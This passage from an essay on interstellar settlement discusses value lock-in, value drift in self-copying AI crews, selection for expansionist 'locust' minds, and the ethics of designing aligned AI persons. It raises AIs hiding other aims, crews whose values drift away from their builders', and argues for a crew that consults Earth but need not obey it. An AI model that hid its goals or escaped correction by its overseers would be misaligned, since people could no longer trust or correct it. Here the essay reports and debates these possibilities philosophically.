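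But microbes may evolve into animals, as they did on Earth after about three billion years. If the same happened elsewhere, a launch meant to spread harmless life could lead to hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation. Without human values, there would be no cruelty for amusement, but the animals would also have no one to treat their injuries or wonder whether their suffering could be prevented, unless evolution eventually produced someone who cared.

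The absence of human values therefore counts in favour of seeding planets with microbes only while nothing on those planets can suffer, and the people who launched the microbes could not stop life that can suffer from evolving. Supporters could choose planets where complex life seems impossible, but their predictions about conditions there would have to hold for billions of years. They could also send the microbes with a crew of kind strangers, who would study the planet on arrival and decide whether to release them.

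## Which values to build in, and whether they would last

Kind strangers deciding whether to release microbes on a new planet would use values their builders chose long before. After thousands of copyings, their successors would use whatever was left of those values. Builders therefore have to decide both what a crew should care about at the start and how free it should be to change its mind.

The mission's designers could fix the crew's values permanently, or let the crew revise any of them through reflection. They could also fix only a small core of constraints, such as a ban on torture, and let the crew revise everything else.

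### Fixed values

Fixing a crew's values keeps hardship and clever arguments from changing them. If kindness is fixed, a crew that runs short of power can't talk itself into switching off its weakest members.

But fixing values protects the builders' mistakes equally well. This is the danger of value lock-in, fixing one set of values so that later reflection cannot change it. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. European builders in 1700 might have sent an honest, brave and devout crew that went on keeping slaves for a million years. Bentham's Bulldog adds that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society in history without serious moral errors.

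The meaning of a value can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose a rule requires a crew to care for its children until they can look after themselves. If the crew's members reproduce by copying themselves as adults, they have to decide whether a ten-minute-old copy is a child. The crew's answer could change over the centuries.

### Values open to revision

Bentham's Bulldog would rather have minds that look for moral truths and sometimes change their priorities when they hear a good argument. The essay sets conditions for AIs to meet before people hand them most of the important decisions. There should be strong evidence that they aren't hiding other aims. They should be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge, and their preferences should change only for good reasons. They should also have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running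 a company.

The main argument for this design is that the alternatives are lock-in and unsteered change. Over very long periods, values either change or stay much the same, and keeping them the same requires lock-in. If nobody steers the change, the values that spread most efficiently will survive, whether or not they are good. The objection that reflective AIs lead to an unfamiliar future therefore applies to unsteered change too, and avoiding such a future would require lock-in.

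The weakness of this dilemma is that change comes in degrees. A crew that develops new tastes in music has changed far less than one that stops minding cruelty. Bentham's Bulldog considers fixing only the most important values, but objects that this would preserve today's errors on the questions with the highest stakes. That is a good reason not to fix a theory of population ethics, since thoughtful people disagree about it, but it does little to justify leaving open whether torture is wrong.

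If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to act like a parliament of the moral theories people would hold after reflection. Suppose 50 per cent of people would want the greatest total wellbeing, 30 per cent would see no reason to create new happy people, and 20 per cent would welcome a new life only if it went better than some minimum. A plan to fill a planet with lives barely worth living might pass by 50 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. A plan for fewer but much happier lives might win 70 votes with none against.

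Some people fear that reflection would replace humane values with tidy theories. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality requires consistency, we should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy will see no need to make it. This reply holds only if we can recognise good philosophy in minds that have surpassed ours. A crew could also make many small revisions, each of which seemed reasonable at the time, and end up with values that its founders would have rejected.

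Such a mistake might be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog points out that humans can also lock in bad institutions, and suggests a legal procedure for taking power back, like a constitutional convention. This could work on Earth, but a distant crew would have to agree to give up its power. The essay also suggests requiring AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it, so that no single company's values prevail. This safeguard would work better far from Earth. Members of a crew could come from several teams and follow the same rule, though they might share blind spots if all the teams had trained them on the same books.

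### A small core of constraints

A core set of constraints might forbid torture, the creation of minds whose lives would be worse than not existing, and the seizure of inhabited worlds. It might also forbid destroying another mind's ability to reconsider its values. Under these constraints, the crew could still discover that its builders were wrong about nearly everything else. The core would also be easier to choose than a full set of values, since people agree most readily about prohibitions.

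A crew could obey every prohibition and still achieve very little. The contented minds, for example, never torture anyone or invade anything. To rule them out, builders would have to add positive values, such as concern for others, and each addition would bring the core closer to a full set of fixed values.

Prohibitions can also fail if the crew obeys them without holding the values behind them. A mind that sees the ban on torture as an obstacle will look for a narrow definition of torture, while one that hates torture because it cares about the victim will apply the ban to cases its builders never imagined. Concern for others belongs in the core partly because the prohibitions depend on it.

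### Losing values through copying

Whatever values the builders choose will last only if the crew's descendants inherit them. Value drift is gradual change in what a lineage of minds cares about, and its simplest cause is copying errors.

If each copying loses 0.1 per cent of what remains of the original values, about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) is left after 1,000 copyings. This assumes that values consist of many separate details, the rate of loss never changes, and nobody repairs the damage. Every detail also counts equally in this calculation, although losing a taste for one kind of joke would matter much less than losing all concern for strangers.

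Now suppose that the parent makes three copies, compares them, and keeps whatever at least two of them agree on. If errors strike each copy independently, the chance that two or more are wrong about the same detail is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about one in a hundred million. The table gives the percentage of the original details that would survive:

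| Number of copyings | No checking | Three copies compared | Five copies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 96 | 99.99 | Almost 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 99.7 | 99.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 97 | 99.99 |

In the earlier example of the self-copying probes, 37 rounds of doubling would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars, but crossing the galaxy in hops of ten light years would take 10,000 rounds. If the copies weren't checked for errors, almost nothing of the original values would survive that many rounds.

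Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, expects advanced minds to reduce copying errors to a negligible level. An upload could confirm that a copy was identical before running it. Builders could also encrypt a machine's control system so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of giving it new goals.

But Bostrom doesn't think this would stop values from changing. Minds grow, learn and influence one another, and people might combine parts of different minds with unpredictable results. Preventing all such changes might require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself. He calls such a society fossilised and undesirable.

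Error correction also suits some designs better than others. It works well for fixed values, because every copy should match the original. An open-minded crew couldn't use it to tell whether a new belief is a discovery or a mistake, since both differ from the original. Builders who chose a small core of fixed values could check those values each time a mind is copied and let the rest change.

### Losing values through selection

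Perfect copying gives no protection against selection, because error correction also preserves whatever makes one lineage multiply faster than others. Suppose one lineage multiplies 1 per cent faster than the others in each round, but starts out outnumbered by a thousand to one. After *n* rounds, its numbers relative to the others have grown by a factor of 1.01ⁿ. That factor reaches 1,000 after about 694 rounds, when the two sides are equal in number. At 500 years a round, this takes about 347,000 years. After another 694 rounds, the faster lineage outnumbers the others by a thousand to one.

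The example assumes that the advantage is constant and fully inherited, that nobody interferes, and that there is always room to grow. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if all the probes roughly doubled in each round, the galaxy would be full after 37 rounds, and the faster lineage's share would have grown only from 1 in a thousand to about 1.4 in a thousand. Selection has longer to work if settlers advance in thousands of short hops. *Space races* similarly argues that settlers who travelled long distances would go through few generations, so competition might lead them to different strategies.

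In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) works out what selection would favour at the edge of an expanding settlement. He assumes that an unclaimed star system belongs to whoever lands first, that settlers' values vary or can change, and that each colony makes its own decisions. If expansion continues long enough, slower settlers will fall behind, and those at the edge will have the highest sustainable average speed and care mainly about whatever keeps them in front.

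Life at the edge would be wasteful, because on average only one of the "seeds" a colony launched would survive to found another. Tough seeds would be extremely valuable. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, about one in a million would survive among seeds twice as good at penetrating space. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fell behind would hurry to catch up rather than stay to build lasting civilisations.

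Hanson acknowledges that he has barely considered slower settlers with different preferences, or colonies that cooperate. Kind strangers who didn't mind arriving late could live for billions of years on the slower-to-use resources that the first wave leaves behind. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The wildfire-like wave of colonization he describes therefore results from competition without rules, which settlers might be able to prevent.

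### Whether goodness can survive competition

Bostrom describes two ways competition could remove what people value while minds become more capable. In one, uploads hire specialists to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually to make their personal decisions. Those who insist on thinking for themselves become like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals replace them. The result could be a brilliant, wealthy society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. A ship of uploads would then have become a ship of unfeeling machines without anyone choosing it. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work.

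People might hope that art and play would survive because they helped our ancestors compete. Dancing well, for example, is a sign of fitness that is hard to fake. Bostrom replies that digital minds could hire an auditor to inspect them directly, just as lenders look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. He argues only that past progress gives us little reason to assume evolution will continue in a good direction, and he doesn't predict either scenario.

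Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise the kinds of mind people value, whereas a smaller power that tried this would fall behind its rivals. No government could collect taxes across a hundred light years, but his definition of a singleton also covers a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. A core set of constraints would come close to such a code if every crew carried it from launch.

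Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. In an ordinary race, everyone would prefer to go more slowly, so an agreement to slow down can help them all. Good minds also don't have to lose such a race, because they can usually copy whatever strategy works. A kind crew can expand as fast as a crew that wants paperclips, and then use the stars differently. The extra instructions for doing so would add almost no weight. If they slowed the ship by one part in a billion, it would be one light year behind after a journey of a billion light years.

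The strategy of copying fails against minds that Carlsmith calls locusts, which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster, while a kind crew would want to live there. No agreement could stop the race, since the locust enjoys it. Good minds might also fall behind because they protect the weak, stop to think or refuse to lie. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least with locusts. But he also finds the necessary control frightening, because whoever had the power to ban locusts could suppress much else.

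One reader of the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reached a star system first could defend it with few resources, and therefore expected that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. A supporter of this view argued that attackers would need far more resources than defenders because distances in space are so great, but granted that the most efficient structures there might be easy targets. Easy defence would protect any first arrivals from invasion, including locusts, and it would not help kind settlers reach new systems before the locusts did.

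Carlsmith admits that a galaxy of locusts might have some value. They would need intelligence to build spaceships, they might be conscious, and their ways of life might be as varied as an ecosystem. An audience member suggested that competition could reward goodness, as markets reward people who serve others. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay. Unfeeling machines that wanted staples and paperclips could trade successfully without making anyone's life better.

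### What builders owe the minds they make

Builders worried about drift and competition might try to make a crew's loyalty unbreakable. But if the crew is sentient, it has interests of its own, and the builders might have no right to do this.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, raises this problem for AIs with moral standing similar to a human's. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it never to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. His main example is Klara, the robot companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel. She wants only to serve the girl her owners assign her to. Klara is happy and makes others happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks nobody should build her, because her makers gave her the intelligence to understand her own worth without the ability to feel it.

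Schwitzgebel argues from consistency. Everyone agrees that we should recognise the moral worth of other people, so it would be odd to make an exception of ourselves. It would be like seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, respecting all of them, and then ceasing to respect one when you notice that it is you. He accepts that classical utilitarians will probably be unpersuaded, since a world of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering.

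The kind strangers would pass his test if their concern for everyone included themselves, but not if their builders made them put human interests first in every conflict. The uploads would start with whatever self-respect the original people had. The contented minds are a less clear case, because they serve nobody but may be unable to think about what they deserve.

Steve Petersen, whom Schwitzgebel discusses, has defended making AI servants. A person can think carefully and choose to wash dishes for a living, so he sees nothing wrong with designing an AI that would think carefully and choose the same. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied in earlier work that the human dishwasher first had a childhood in which she could explore and reject the values others wanted for her, and that AI persons should have a similar period before committing themselves.

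A crew would need this period before launch, because nobody can leave a ship between stars. The builders would also have to accept refusals. If 30 per cent of the minds refused to go, they would have to raise about 1,430 to get a crew of 1,000, and find the other 430 a decent life at home.

Pruss (2026) objects more radically that people make artefacts for their own purposes, and that making a person for a purpose treats that person as a mere means. Pruss thinks this is wrong even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life. Pruss also holds that nobody has a right to control a digital person by designing their basic aims. On this view, self-respect and a long childhood wouldn't make the kind strangers acceptable. The objection to designed aims might not apply to an exact upload, but it would apply to an upload whose builders had edited out her bad temper.

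Parents also try to make their children kind, and few people call this manipulation. Pruss could answer that parents influence a child who already has inclinations of her own, whereas builders decide all of a mind's inclinations. This is a real difference, but leaving the mind without values wouldn't solve the problem, because a mind that cares about nothing has no reason to reflect on anything. Choosing its values at random would make them less predictable, but no more its own.

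Manipulation normally means getting around someone's judgement, so builders can't manipulate a mind in this sense before it exists. They can still wrong it by making it unable to question the values they gave it. Its later approval doesn't show that they treated it well, because Klara would approve of her design too. A better test is whether the mind could learn how and why its builders chose its values, consider living differently, and act on its conclusion.

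Completely fixed values fail this test. A small core of fixed values comes much closer to passing, since few people feel less free because they could never bring themselves to torture a child. Builders can also defend such a core to the crew, because each member would benefit from the others' restraint. They couldn't defend a rule that the crew must always obey Earth in the same way.

### Whether to wait

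The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing before it takes any step it can't reverse. They call this the long reflection. Settling other stars is an obvious example of an irreversible step.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gives a different reason to wait. A galactic civilisation might be able to destroy itself completely, for example with self-copying machines or by triggering vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to light speed and destroy everything it reached. Stone thinks such a disaster is almost inevitable without very widespread and effective government, because so many independent groups would have so long to cause it. Like Torres in the essay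 for Nautilus, Stone therefore rejects the common belief that settling space makes humanity safer.

Suppose each independent civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster. A single civilisation would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it for a million years, but the chance that a thousand civilisations would all avoid it is only about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that the disaster is physically possible and that the risk never falls. The reader who thought that defence would take few resources put the chance that anyone could cause vacuum decay at around 40 per cent. If nobody can, adding more civilisations does not increase that danger.

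Another of Carlsmith's readers, who had also replied to Stone, was more hopeful about government, arguing that people have made progress at governing themselves in only a few thousand years and with poor technology. But the reader worried about launching before anyone knows how colonies would behave. Colonies might destroy one another if attack is easier than defence, and if defence is easier, nobody could rescue the victims of a cruel colony.

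Waiting has drawbacks too. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković warns that people may take sceptical arguments too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space. A long wait could also be reckless if civilisation is in danger at home. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, by the same arithmetic as the copying example. The proposal therefore puts safety before reflection.

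Careful builders could also lose to careless ones. If two groups spread from the Sun at the same speed, the later one will find every system taken, however short its delay. The delay might make up for this if it produced better ships. Suppose the careless group's frontier moves at 2 per cent of light speed and has a thousand-year start. A frontier moving at 2.02 per cent will overtake it about 2,000 light years from home, 101,000 years after the careless group set out, provided that the earlier settlers let the newcomers refuel. Hanson found that, in the cases he could solve, even settlers who cared only about keeping up with the frontier should wait until growth at home had slowed.

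To prevent careless launches, someone would have to stop everyone from leaving the solar system. An authority strong enough to do that could lock in its own values, and it might never agree that the reflection was over. People might also still disagree after centuries of thought.

As an alternative to staying home or releasing self-copying probes, humans could send one crew to Proxima Centauri with a rule in its core against launching further ships until it had consulted Earth. The delay in messages would be no great obstacle at that distance. If the crew took 400 years to prepare the next launch, it could exchange messages with Earth about 47 times first. The rule would need a time limit, in case Earth fell silent, and it should require the crew to consult Earth but not to obey it. It would also have to apply to any ships the crew eventually sent, although a question and its answer would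 take two thousand years at a distance of a thousand light years.
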